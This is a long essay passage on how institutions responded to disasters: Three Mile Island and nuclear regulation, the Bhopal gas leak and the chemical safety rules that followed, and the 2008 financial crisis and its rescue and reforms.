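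Much of this happened before anyone knew how badly the reactor had melted. Nobody could enter the building until July 1980. In 1982 workers lowered a camera into the core and found a large empty space where its upper part had been. They removed the top of the vessel in July 1984, began to take out the fuel in October 1985 and finished in January 1990. Engineers established only during this work that about half the core had melted and that some 20 tons of molten material had flowed to the bottom of the steel vessel. In early 1980 an NRC inquiry led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin had estimated that a substantial amount of fuel would have begun to melt if the valve had stayed open another 30 to 60 minutes, although this had already happened.

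The mistake did little harm to the first reforms, because they depended on knowing why the operators had cut the water, which investigators could establish from testimony and instrument records. As with the Titanic's hull, people could fix one part of the problem while they were wrong about another. They were also lucky that the vessel held. Nobody in 1979 could have explained why, because nobody knew how severely the accident had tested it.

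### An inspection body that the companies own

The Kemeny Commission recommended that the nuclear industry set and police its own standards. In response, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Atlanta-based Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. According to NEI, INPO's purpose is to promote excellence in training, plant management and operations. Some people now propose a similar body for AI companies.

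Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant. The team includes people who do the same jobs at other companies, so a control room supervisor from one utility may spend two weeks watching control room staff at another. The reviewers compare what they see with INPO's standards, discuss problems with the plant's managers, and grade the plant from 1 to 5. INPO shares the grades with the chief executives of the other companies but not with the public. It also collects fault reports from every plant and sends the lessons from the important ones to all its members. Its reviewers later check whether each plant has acted on them. If this system had existed in 1978, Dunn's warning could have reached Three Mile Island without depending on one manager answering another.

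The political scientist Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO, explains why nuclear companies let each other's employees inspect them. After Three Mile Island, executives believed that another serious accident anywhere could close plants everywhere, so each company had a strong interest in how the worst one behaved. They also had less to lose by sharing information than most firms, because American electric utilities in 1979 were mostly regional monopolies with regulated prices. A utility in Ohio was not trying to win customers from one in Pennsylvania. The industry's mutual insurer gave them another reason to take part by linking its terms to INPO's assessments.

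Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO had criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years before the NRC closed it in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent a damning assessment to the directors of the company that ran the plant, and its two top executives left in 1988. Rees argues that INPO's influence depended on the NRC's backing. Companies could accept private criticism more easily when the alternative was a public order to shut down.

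### Are such accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote a paper on the accident for the Kemeny Commission and later developed it into *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some accidents result from how a system is built, and that better operators and managers cannot eliminate them.

Perrow's theory concerns systems that are interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. At Three Mile Island, for example, a pump failure, a stuck valve and a misleading light combined to produce a high water reading during a leak. Tight coupling means that one step follows another quickly, with little slack, so people cannot stop the process while they work out what is happening. In a system with both properties, small faults will eventually combine in a way nobody expected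 and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, though they may be very rare.

If he is right, extra safety devices can help less than people expect, because each one adds parts that can interact. He also thought managers of these systems face impossible demands, because operators need the freedom to investigate a strange fault on the spot, but tight coupling requires them to follow central instructions quickly and exactly. He recommended abandoning nuclear power.

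A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, responded by studying organisations that seemed to avoid the accidents Perrow's theory predicted. They spent time on US Navy aircraft carriers, in air traffic control centres and at a nuclear power plant. On the carriers they found a strict hierarchy that loosened when the work became dangerous. During flight operations a junior sailor who noticed a problem could stop a landing, and officers deferred to whoever knew most about the task. Crews trained constantly and watched each other's work. They were expected to report their own mistakes and were not punished for doing so. This work became known as high-reliability research, and it suggests that an organisation can combine central discipline with local judgement.

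The sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected more directly in a 2001 article, arguing that Three Mile Island was not a normal accident because the company and the regulator already had warnings about the failure. This seems right, since Davis-Besse had shown how a stuck valve could mislead operators, which made the interaction foreseeable by 1979. But Perrow could answer that large organisations handle warnings badly for reasons that are also hard to remove, as Babcock & Wilcox did despite having many competent people.

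The high-reliability findings apply less well to the worst kinds of failure. A carrier crew lands aircraft thousands of times a year and can learn from many small errors. La Porte and Paula Consolini recognised in a 1991 article that some organisations cannot safely learn by trial and error, because the first serious error might do too much harm. These organisations have to rely on simulation, imagination and other people's near misses. The political scientist Scott Sagan later compared the two theories using the record of American nuclear weapons and found more support for Perrow's.

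### How far the rules have held

No American commercial reactor core has melted since 1979. The plants also became much more reliable, producing less than 60 per cent of their potential output around 1980 and about 90 per cent by the early 2000s. This is encouraging, but core melts are so rare that a few decades without one cannot show exactly how much safer the plants became.

The rules also outlasted the public's interest. By the time attention in Congress had faded, the NRC had inspectors at every plant and INPO had its own staff and budget. Their work did not depend on news coverage or a new vote in Congress.

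Even so, the regime came close to failing in 2002, again at Davis-Besse. Workers found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only an inner lining less than half an inch thick still held back the water. The NRC had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but had agreed to let it run until February. The agency's inspector general later found that concern about the cost to the owner had strongly influenced this decision. The Kemeny Commission had criticised the agency for the same kind of concession in 1979.

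On May 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which began the largest changes to the regime since the accident. It gave the NRC until late November 2026 to rewrite its regulations. POWER Magazine's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) describes the main requirements. The NRC must decide on licences for new reactors within 18 months and on the continued operation of existing ones within 12. It must also replace the principle that plants should keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, and weigh economic and national security benefits alongside safety. The agency can lose part of its fees if it misses the licensing deadlines, according to POWER Magazine's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026).

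The order blames slow and expensive regulation for the decline of nuclear construction. Its preamble says that 133 civilian reactors were authorised between 1954 and 1978, and that only two approved since then have entered commercial operation. Regulation after Three Mile Island added costs and delays, but it cannot explain the whole decline. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident, as demand for electricity slowed and construction costs rose.

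In February 2026 the NRC announced a reorganisation that puts licensing and inspection staff into the same divisions. The change is meant to improve coordination, but it could also expose inspectors to pressure from licensing deadlines. In July the agency proposed a 553-page licensing rule. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, describes it as possibly the agency's most consequential in a generation. A further proposal in September would change oversight as well as licensing and apply to existing plants, as gHale (2026) reports in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*.

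In early October the NRC completed what it calls the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order. Companies applying for commercial licences can now reuse test data and analysis from reactor projects run by the energy and defence departments. Critics feared this would weaken independent review. The agency added a passage to the rule confirming that safety standards had not changed, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

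These changes may remove some rules that cost a great deal and protect nobody. It is too early to tell from the accident record, and a nuclear regulator shouldn't wait for accidents to find out. The loss of experienced staff is easier to observe. The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time jobs at the NRC, and in May 2026 Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the agency was losing its most senior people. He expected "interns and fellows" to replace them, FedScoop reports.

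## Bhopal: the deaths in one country, the strongest rules in another

At Three Mile Island, the people in danger lived in the same country as the people who rewrote the rules. The Bhopal disaster killed residents of an Indian city, many of them very poor, but the most detailed new rules were American.

Late on December 2, 1984, a storage tank began to overheat at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India. Within hours about 40 tons of toxic gas had drifted over the city and killed thousands of people. The factory belonged to Union Carbide India Limited, in which the American company Union Carbide owned just over half the shares. Indian investors, including the government, owned the rest.

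### What happened in the tank

The factory made a pesticide called Sevin from methyl isocyanate (MIC), a very poisonous liquid that boils at about 39°C. MIC reacts with water, and the heat this gives off speeds up the reaction. In a closed tank, the pressure climbs until a valve opens or the tank bursts. MIC is therefore safest when kept cold, dry and in small amounts. The tank at Bhopal held about 40 tons. *The export of hazardous industries in 2015* reports that large German and Japanese companies would not store MIC in big tanks.

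*The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) describes a pesticide factory in decline. Crop failures had left Indian farmers with little money for pesticides, and the factory was running at a quarter of its capacity. In July 1984 the local managers were told to close it and prepare it for sale. Nobody bought it, so it stayed open, with safety standards far below those of its sister plant in Institute, West Virginia. Local officials knew about the problems but were afraid of losing a large employer.

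That night about a ton of water got into the tank. An operator noticed the pressure at 11 p.m., when it was high but still within the tank's working range. By 12.15 a.m. it was rising rapidly, according to *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984*, a summary by the British safety regulator, HSE. The safety valve gave way at around 1 a.m.

Three systems should have prevented the release or made it smaller, and none was working. A refrigeration unit should have kept the MIC cold enough to slow any reaction, but staff had drained its coolant to use elsewhere in the plant. A scrubber should have neutralised escaping gas with caustic soda, but it had been off for three weeks. A flare tower should have burned off the gas, but it had been out of service for three months. Even in working order, the scrubber and the flare would probably not have coped, because their designers had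 planned for much smaller leaks. Smithsonian Magazine reports that employees did not react immediately to the alarm because it sounded the same as the one for practice drills, which they heard about 20 times a week.

The Bhopal disaster also had precursors. A leak of another gas, phosgene, killed a worker at the factory in December 1981. Five months later, a team from the parent company inspected the plant and listed dozens of hazards. A local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, published several articles warning that the factory could destroy the city. In *UCC's Report*, published by a campaign group, Jayaprakash says that Union Carbide received a warning on September 11, 1984, about a possible runaway reaction in stored MIC, and asks why it did not alert Bhopal. If he is right, the company made much the same mistake as Babcock & Wilcox did with Dunn's memo, though Union Carbide's warning came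 less than three months before the disaster.

### How did the water get in?

People still disagree about how the water got into the tank. In one account, which Broughton says is apparently correct, it leaked past a faulty valve while workers were washing out pipes. Critics of the company blame such a mistake on poor design and on cuts to staffing, training and maintenance at a factory that was losing money.

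Union Carbide claims that somebody put water in the tank on purpose. In a 1988 paper Ashok Kalelkar, a consultant working for the company, argued that a disgruntled worker had connected a hose directly to the tank. He thought that water from the pipe washing could not have travelled far enough to reach it, and that operators had altered their logs to hide what they knew. Broughton calls the company's sabotage stories fabrications and says numerous independent sources have disputed them. One of the stories involved an unknown group of Sikh extremists. An entry in the *Lessons Learned Database* of IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, leaves the question open. It gives the basic cause as water in the tank, followed by "isolation error or sabotage?" Union Carbide settled the case against it, so no civil court had to decide.

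Sabotage may explain how the water got into the tank, but it seems a weaker defence of the factory. A person with a hose could kill thousands of people only because 40 tons of MIC stood in one tank, the refrigeration was off and families lived next to the fence. Union Carbide had largely conceded this by March 1985, when its investigators reported that the safety systems had not been working. Its chairman, Warren Anderson, said the plant should not have been operating in that condition.

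The two sides disagreed about what had started the reaction, which mattered a great deal for who should pay, but they agreed on much of what had made it so deadly. Legislators could act on that agreement, because limits on storage, working safety equipment and an emergency plan all help whether a careless worker or a malicious one lets the water in. Congress passed its first law in response to Bhopal two years before Kalelkar's paper, and governments likewise acted on COVID-19 while its origin was still in dispute.

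The uncertainty did more harm in Bhopal itself, because doctors there needed to know what was in the cloud to choose a treatment, while a committee in Washington could write a law without knowing. By 2005 Union Carbide had still not stated exactly what the cloud contained, according to Broughton. MIC breaks down at high temperatures into products that include hydrogen cyanide, and the tank had become hot enough for this. Some victims had the cherry-red blood typical of cyanide poisoning, and many improved after treatment with sodium thiosulfate, which works against cyanide but not against MIC. The company first recommended the drug but later withdrew its advice, and it firmly denied that there had been any cyanide.

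### Who counted the dead

The lowest figures are official counts of people who died at the time. IChemE gives 2,153, and another official figure is 2,259. The state government later confirmed 3,787 deaths from the gas, which is probably where the common figure of 3,800 comes from. The highest figures include people who died over the following years. Broughton cites estimates of up to 10,000 deaths in the first few days and a further 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over two decades. Amnesty International's total is more than 22,000.

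The counts differ partly because they cover different periods and partly because information is missing. Nobody knew how many people had lived in the shanty town beside the factory, and many of those exposed left the city and never came back. According to *A comparative assessment of major international disasters*, nobody measured how much gas people in different areas had breathed, because the authorities had no plan for this and lacked the expertise. Without those measurements, researchers cannot easily tell whether the gas caused a death from lung disease ten years later.

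By October 2003, officials had awarded compensation for 15,310 deaths, about four times the state government's figure. They may have accepted some mistaken claims, but the number of awards is hard to reconcile with a toll of 3,800.

### What the survivors received

Bhopal was a survivable disaster because India still had its parliament, courts and engineers, and Union Carbide still had other factories it could make safer. But the people who had breathed the gas had little say in what happened next.

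In March 1985 India's Parliament gave the government the sole right to represent the victims in court. The law was meant to speed up their claims, but it also prevented them from choosing their own lawyers or refusing a settlement. The government, which had a stake in the factory, sued in New York and argued that Indian courts were not equipped for such a case. An American judge sent the case to India anyway in 1986.

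In February 1989 the Indian government, which had asked for more than $3 billion, accepted $470 million in a settlement mediated by the Supreme Court of India. Union Carbide's share price rose by 7 per cent when the company announced the settlement. The amount was based on about 3,000 deaths and 102,000 permanent disabilities, but officials eventually made awards to 554,895 injured people as well as the families of the dead. Divided equally among them, $470 million is a little over $800 each, before interest. The average payment for a death was $2,200.

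The Supreme Court upheld the settlement in 1991 but allowed criminal cases to go ahead. In June 2010, more than 25 years after the leak, a court in Bhopal convicted seven former managers and executives of the Indian company of causing death by negligence. It sentenced them to two years in prison and released them on bail the same day. Police had arrested and freed Anderson within days of the disaster. He never returned to India for trial and died in 2014. The government asked the Supreme Court in 2010 to reopen the settlement and award over $1 billion more. The court refused in March 2023.

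Union Carbide also closed the factory without fully cleaning it up, and chemicals and heavy metals seeped into the groundwater. In January 2025, after an order from the state's high court, trucks took 337 tonnes of stored toxic waste to an incinerator about 250 kilometres away, but the contaminated soil and groundwater remained. Residents near the incinerator protested against the waste's arrival.

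### How another country's disaster became American law

Americans had trouble dismissing Bhopal as a foreign accident because Union Carbide also made MIC at Institute. The company stopped production there after Bhopal, spent about $5 million on safety, and restarted in May 1985. On August 11, a different poisonous chemical leaked from the plant and sent about 135 people to hospital. Nobody died, but the accident made it much harder to argue that such leaks happened only in poor countries.

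Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in October 1986. It requires each state to have an emergency commission and each district to have a committee of officials, firefighters, health workers and company representatives that writes a plan for a chemical accident. A plant that holds more than a set amount of an extremely hazardous substance must notify these bodies, help with the plan and report any serious leak immediately. It must also give the local fire department a yearly list of its hazardous chemicals. Hospital staff in Bhopal had not known which gas they were dealing with, and the act makes a repeat of that less likely. The act also created the public register of toxic emissions.

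The act mostly made companies disclose their hazards, but the Clean Air Act amendments of November 1990 also made them responsible for preventing accidents. Anyone handling extremely hazardous substances now has a general duty to identify the dangers, run a safe plant and limit the damage if something escapes. Congress also ordered two agencies to write detailed rules and created the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board to find out why accidents happen.

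The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers, issued its process safety management standard in February 1992. It applies to any workplace that holds more than 250 pounds of MIC, less than a three-hundredth of the amount in the Bhopal tank. A company must study what could go wrong in each process and update the study at least every five years. It must inspect and maintain its safety equipment, train its operators and investigate near misses. Before changing any equipment, it must also review the effect of the change. If managers at Bhopal had followed this last rule, someone would have had to explain in writing why it was safe to remove the coolant from the refrigeration unit.

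Bhopal was one reason for the standard. Another was an explosion in October 1989 at a Phillips plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, which killed 23 people. OSHA proposed the standard nine months later, so it followed several crises in a row, one of the conditions on Balleisen's list.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote the companion rule, which protects people outside the plant. Congress had set a deadline of November 1993, but the agency finished in June 1996, and companies then had three years to comply. According to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), each plant must work out the consequences of its worst possible release, review its accident history, run prevention and emergency programmes, and send the agency a risk management plan. The strictest of the rule's three levels is essentially the same as the OSHA standard. The simplest level covers processes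 that have had no recent accident affecting people or the environment off the site and have no homes, schools or similar places within reach of a worst-case release.

The United States took more than 14 years after the leak to put working rules in place, even though the leak was shocking and an American accident followed the next summer. Its experience still offers the adaptive optimist some encouragement, since the country learned from a catastrophe without suffering one of the same size. But a country can learn from another's disaster only if it remains unharmed enough to respond, and the United States did because the gas stayed within a few miles of the factory.

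### India's own laws

India also passed laws that were fairly strong on paper. The Environment Protection Act of 1986 lets the national government set pollution standards, inspect factories, close dangerous ones and cut off their water and electricity. In 1987 Parliament amended the Factories Act so that committees must assess the sites of new hazardous plants, and companies must prepare emergency plans and tell workers and neighbours about the dangers. *Establishing the National Institute for Research in Environmental Health, India* lists further rules on hazardous waste in 1989 and on chemical emergencies in 1996. The Public Liability Insurance Act of 1991 requires companies that handle hazardous substances to carry insurance, so that accident victims can receive some money quickly without proving fault. It set the payment for a death at 25,000 rupees, then worth little more than $1,000.

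Enforcement was the larger problem. Broughton's review, written 20 years after the leak, found that the government had usually put economic growth ahead of its environmental laws. Small factories were discharging untreated waste into rivers, and officials had lifted some bans on industrial development in ecologically sensitive areas. Most of these examples concern pollution rather than sudden accidents, so they are only indirect evidence about the risk of another Bhopal.

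A leak in the city of Visakhapatnam is more direct evidence. On May 7, 2020, styrene vapour escaped from a storage tank at the LG Polymers factory and killed 12 people. The liquid had heated up and begun to react with itself while the plant was idle during a COVID-19 lockdown. A state committee found that the cooling had been inadequate and the sirens had not sounded. The company had also been operating without a valid environmental clearance. India's rules, the first of which were 34 years old, already covered most of these failures, but nobody had made the factory comply.

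### Have the American rules prevented accidents?

There is little evidence on whether the EPA rule has reduced accidents. Serious accidents at plants covered by the rule fell 45 per cent, from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, according to agency figures in Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* (2026). But the rule had already been in force for 15 years by 2014. The figures also include no comparison with similar plants outside the rule, so better technology or changes in the industry could explain much of the decline.

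The evidence on the public register is better. In 1995 the economist James Hamilton found that companies listed in the first release lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the figures came out. In 1997 Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies with the largest losses later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. But the register mainly measures routine pollution, so a factory with an excellent record could still have a disastrous accident.

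The American chemical manufacturers' association responded to Bhopal in 1988 by voluntarily adopting Responsible Care, a code of good practice that its members had to follow. Andrew King and Michael Lenox reported in 2000 that members had reduced their emissions more slowly than comparable companies outside the programme. Unlike INPO, Responsible Care then had no outside inspections and did not expel members who ignored the code.

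The rules also have a gap directly relevant to Bhopal. They cover only listed chemicals, chosen mostly for being toxic, flammable or explosive, but some fairly ordinary substances become dangerous when they mix or overheat. In 2002 the Chemical Safety Board reviewed 167 serious accidents of this kind since 1980, which had killed 108 people. More than half involved chemicals that the OSHA and EPA rules did not cover. The board asked OSHA to extend its standard, but two decades later OSHA had not done so. The fertiliser that exploded in West, Texas, in 2013, killing 15 people, was not on the lists either.

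### The board and the rules in 2026

The Chemical Safety Board began work in 1998, eight years after Congress created it. It has about 50 employees and a budget of around $14 million, and it cannot fine anyone or issue rules. After an accident, OSHA and the EPA mainly look for violations, while the board looks for causes, which may include things that broke no rule, such as tired workers or postponed maintenance. It has made more than 1,000 recommendations. One of its investigations concerned the old Union Carbide plant at Institute, by then owned by Bayer, where an explosion in 2008 killed two workers and threw debris against the shield around a tank of MIC. Bayer stopped making MIC there in 2011, after the investigation drew attention to how close the plant had come to a much worse accident.

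President Trump has repeatedly proposed ending the board's funding, arguing that it duplicates the work of other agencies. Congress has refused each time. For 2026 it approved $14 million, by 397 votes to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate, according to IHMM's *Chemical Safety Board Funding* (2026). The administration has again requested no funding for 2027, according to CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027*.

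Two fatal accidents happened during this argument. A leak at the Ames Goldsmith plant in West Virginia killed two workers in the spring of 2026, according to WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters* (2026). On May 26, a tank failure at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, killed 11 people. The board was already investigating when a House committee considered cutting its budget to about $8.2 million, Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board* reports. The committee approved $14 million instead, according to KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026). The full Congress has not settled the 2027 budget, and a temporary law funds federal agencies until December 11.

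The board could also stop functioning without a vote to close it. It should have five members but had only two in November 2025. The EPA's inspector general, who oversees the board, lists the vacancies as one of the board's two greatest management problems (EPA OIG, 2026). Both remaining members' terms end in February 2027, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*.

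The EPA's accident rule has changed with each recent president. In January 2017, after the explosion in West, the Obama administration added requirements for outside audits and studies of safer technology. The first Trump administration repealed most of them in 2019, before they took effect. The Biden administration restored and expanded them in 2024, with most deadlines in May 2027. In February 2026 the agency proposed to remove or weaken most of the 2024 additions, and it expects to finish the new rule late this year, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026). The proposal would keep the core of the 1996 rule.

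The EPA estimates that its proposed rollbacks would save companies about $235 million to $242 million a year, mostly because existing plants would no longer have to adopt safer technology. Industry groups support the proposal. According to The New Lede's *Proposed EPA rollbacks would put communities at greater risk for chemical disasters*, the American Chemistry Council told a hearing in March that its members had cut unplanned releases by 22 per cent since 2017. The Chemical Safety Board called the proposal "a significant step backwards".

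One of the agency's reasons is that it lacks specific data showing that some of the requirements reduce accidents. It is reasonable to ask for evidence before imposing large costs, but most of the 2024 requirements are not yet in force, so they cannot have produced any accident data, and neither could the 2017 versions. Accident counts would in any case be a poor guide to the risk of a disaster as rare as Bhopal, just as the clean record of Atlantic steamers was before the Titanic.

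## The 2008 financial crisis: a collapse stopped by public rescue

In September 2008, losses on American mortgages set off a panic that reached banks across the United States and Europe within days, whereas the harm at Bhopal was local. Ten large financial institutions failed, nearly failed or changed their structure that month, according to *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, by Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, three members of the commission that Congress appointed to investigate. The financial system survived because public institutions outside it supplied enough money to stop the collapse.

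### How bad mortgages became a run

A bank run happens when depositors rush to withdraw their money because they expect others to do the same. A bank lends most of its deposits for years but promises to repay them on demand, so even a healthy bank cannot repay everyone at once. The United States has insured most ordinary deposits since the 1930s, which gives small savers little reason to run. The run of 2008 came mainly from companies and funds whose loans to financial firms were uninsured.

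In the years before the crisis, lenders made trillions of dollars of poor-quality home loans. Banks bundled them into securities, agencies rated the securities safe, and investors around the world bought them, as CNNMoney's *Financial crisis was avoidable* (2011) recounts. A lender that immediately sold a loan had little reason to care whether the borrower could repay it. When house prices began to fall, more borrowers defaulted and the securities lost value.

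Large losses don't always cause a panic. American shares lost trillions of dollars between 2000 and 2002 without bringing down a major bank. The mortgage losses did more damage because many of the firms that owned the securities had bought them with borrowed money.

A firm's capital is the difference between what it owns and what it owes, and it absorbs losses before the firm's lenders lose anything. A firm with $100 of assets and $97 of debt has $3 of capital, so a 3 per cent fall in the value of its assets wipes out its capital. The investment bank Bear Stearns had almost the same ratio of capital to assets at the end of 2007, with $11.8 billion of capital and nearly $400 billion of assets.

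Bear Stearns was also borrowing as much as $70 billion overnight. Firms like it raised much of this money through repos, in which a borrower sells a security and promises to buy it back, often the next day, for slightly more. A repo lender who doubts the security or the borrower can refuse to renew the loan the next morning without investigating. The borrower then has to sell assets to raise cash, which pushes down prices and causes losses at every other firm that holds similar assets. Hennessey and colleagues describe such firms as betting both that their housing investments were sound and that overnight money would always be available.

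### Why the failure of Lehman Brothers spread

Bear Stearns ran out of willing lenders in March 2008. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, helped a larger bank, JPMorgan Chase, buy it. People who had lent to other big firms could reasonably conclude that officials would protect them too. They learned otherwise on September 15, when Lehman Brothers, an investment bank with more than $600 billion of assets, filed for bankruptcy.

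One of Lehman's creditors was the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund. Such funds invest customers' money in safe, short-term securities such as Treasury bonds and highly rated corporate debt, according to the commission's history of them, quoted by Crane Data. Customers treated the funds like bank accounts and expected to get back every dollar they put in. Lehman's debt made up little more than 1 per cent of the Reserve Primary Fund's assets, but the day after the bankruptcy the fund announced that its shares were worth 97 cents each.

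Investors then withdrew roughly $300 billion from similar funds, most of which had lost nothing on Lehman. Those funds bought the short-term debt that ordinary companies issue to pay wages and suppliers, so the panic threatened businesses that had nothing to do with housing.

Losses on Lehman's debts explain only part of the panic. Hennessey and colleagues distinguish contagion, in which one firm's failure causes losses at the firms it dealt with, from a common shock, in which unconnected firms fail together because they have made the same bad bet. The insurer AIG needed rescuing the day after Lehman's bankruptcy, mostly because it had sold guarantees on mortgage securities. Few firms had disclosed how much housing risk they held, so lenders couldn't tell which would fail next and reduced lending to nearly all of them. Loosening the ties between firms limits contagion but does little against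 a common shock.

Officials said they had no legal power to save Lehman, because the Fed could lend only against adequate collateral and Lehman did not have enough. The economist Laurence Ball argued in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018) that Lehman's collateral was sufficient.

### What the rescue took

The main American rescues took seven months, and most of the money came within five weeks of September and October.

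| Date in 2008 | Rescue | Size |
|---|---|---|
| March | Fed loan to help JPMorgan Chase buy Bear Stearns | about $29 billion |
| September 7 | Treasury support for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies with government backing | up to $200 billion |
| September 16 | Fed loan to AIG | $85 billion, with total support later reaching about $182 billion |
| September 19 | Treasury guarantee for money market funds | covered funds holding more than $3 trillion |
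| October 3 | Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) | up to $700 billion |
| October 14 | Federal guarantee of new bank debt | about $346 billion at its peak |

The Treasury used TARP to buy shares in hundreds of banks, beginning with $125 billion for nine of the largest. In May 2009, after the worst of the panic was over, the Fed published stress tests that estimated how much the 19 largest banks would lose in a deeper recession. Ten of them needed a total of about $75 billion more capital, and the Treasury had promised to supply whatever private investors would not.

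Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that 12 of the country's 13 most important financial institutions had been at risk of failing within a week or two. The commission's *Conclusions* describe a choice between risking the collapse of the economy and committing "trillions of taxpayer dollars". Most of the money was in loans, guarantees and investments, which the recipients largely repaid. The Congressional Budget Office later put the final cost of the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) at about $31 billion.

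Officials who order a rescue have a reason to say it was necessary. In 2010 the economists Alan Blinder and Mark Zandi estimated that without the financial rescue and the government's other spending, American output that year would have been about 11.5 per cent lower, with 8.5 million fewer jobs. Their figures come from a model, and nobody can check them against a 2008 in which the government did nothing. The days after Lehman's bankruptcy are more direct evidence, because officials let one large firm fail and almost immediately had to protect AIG and every money market fund.

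Even with the rescue, unemployment reached 10 per cent and millions of families lost their homes. But the country still had working banks, courts and regulators, so it could write new rules.

Most of the rescuers' powers were decades old. Congress had created the Fed in 1913, after a panic in 1907, and in 1932 it allowed the Fed to lend to companies other than banks in an emergency. The Fed used this power to save AIG without a new law. TARP needed one, and the House of Representatives rejected the first version on September 29, two weeks after Lehman's bankruptcy. If Congress had also needed to create a central bank, the help would almost certainly have come too late.

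The rescuers also did not depend on the firms they were saving. The Fed can create dollars, while an ordinary bank needs to attract money before it can lend. The Treasury could still borrow cheaply because frightened investors were buying its bonds. Iceland's banks, by contrast, had grown to about ten times the size of its economy and owed much of their debt in currencies its central bank could not create. The three largest collapsed within about a week in October 2008, and Iceland had to borrow from the International Monetary Fund and other countries.

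Adaptive optimists can fairly cite 2008 as an example of resilience, a society's ability to absorb a shock, limit the damage and keep functioning. But that resilience came from institutions that already existed and were larger than the failing system.

### The new rules

On July 21, 2010, President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, which runs to more than 800 pages. The act created a council of regulators to look for risks to the whole financial system and a bureau to protect borrowers. It limited banks' trading for their own profit. It also moved many derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, into clearing houses that collect collateral from both sides.

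The act made stress tests a regular requirement. The Fed estimates how much each large bank would lose on its loans and investments in a hypothetical recession, and a bank that would lose too much capital must hold more or pay less to its shareholders. Large banks must also write resolution plans, often called living wills, which explain how they could go through bankruptcy without a public rescue. In April 2016 regulators rejected the plans of five of the eight most important banks and told them to fix the faults. The act also lets the government take control of a firm and wind it down if its bankruptcy would endanger the financial system, a power officials lacked when Lehman failed.

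The main capital rules came from Basel III, an agreement that bank regulators from the major economies published in December 2010. It deals mostly with common equity, the capital that comes from shareholders and retained profits. Regulators measure this against a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones. Basel III raised the minimum from 2 per cent to 4.5 per cent and added a buffer of 2.5 per cent, so a bank that falls below 7 per cent must limit its dividends. The largest banks must hold more equity. Another rule makes large banks hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals.

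The common equity of the largest American banks rose from about 5.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to more than 12 per cent by 2016, according to the Fed. Like lifeboats, capital helps whatever caused the trouble, so regulators do not have to predict the next bad bet.

Dodd-Frank also made another rescue harder. Congress barred the Fed from lending to a single failing company, as the Fed had done with AIG, and required the Treasury's approval for broader emergency lending. The agency that insures deposits would need Congress's permission to guarantee bank debt widely again, and the TARP law had already stopped the Treasury from repeating its guarantee of money market funds. Supporters hoped that firms would take fewer risks if they expected no help. But these limits could add a danger of their own, as the Eastland's extra boats did. Bernanke and the two Treasury secretaries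 who ran the rescue, Henry Paulson and Timothy Geithner, warned in *Firefighting* (2019) that if firms take the risks anyway, officials will have fewer ways to stop the next panic.

### Three accounts from one commission

The commission published its report in January 2011, six months after Dodd-Frank became law. Its ten members split along party lines, HousingWire reports. The six Democrats supported the main report, three Republicans wrote one dissent, and the fourth Republican, Peter Wallison, wrote another.

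The majority concluded that the crisis was avoidable and blamed failures of regulation and corporate governance, excessive borrowing, and poorly prepared officials. In his 93-page dissent, Wallison instead blamed the government's housing policy, according to another HousingWire article. He argued that the government had pushed Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and other lenders to lower their standards, which created a huge stock of bad loans. In RealClearMarkets' *The Crisis Commission's Failure* (2011), he complained that his colleagues had produced a narrative but no coherent description of the cause.

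The majority had a good answer on Fannie and Freddie. At the end of 2008, among borrowers with weak credit scores, about 6 per cent of the loans backed by the two companies were seriously overdue, compared with about 28 per cent of the loans that private firms had turned into securities.

Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas thought both explanations focused too narrowly on the United States. Britain, Spain and Australia also had housing bubbles, with very different systems of mortgage finance, and banks failed in European countries that had stricter regulation. The three therefore began their explanation with the abundance of cheap credit in both the United States and Europe. They criticised the majority's "almost 550-page report" for listing everything that had gone wrong without separating the essential causes from the minor ones.

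The comparison weakens any account that blames the crisis only on Washington, but it does not clear American regulators. German banks had bought American mortgage securities, so poor supervision in one country could cause losses in another. A worldwide credit bubble could also have hurt banks less if they had held more capital.

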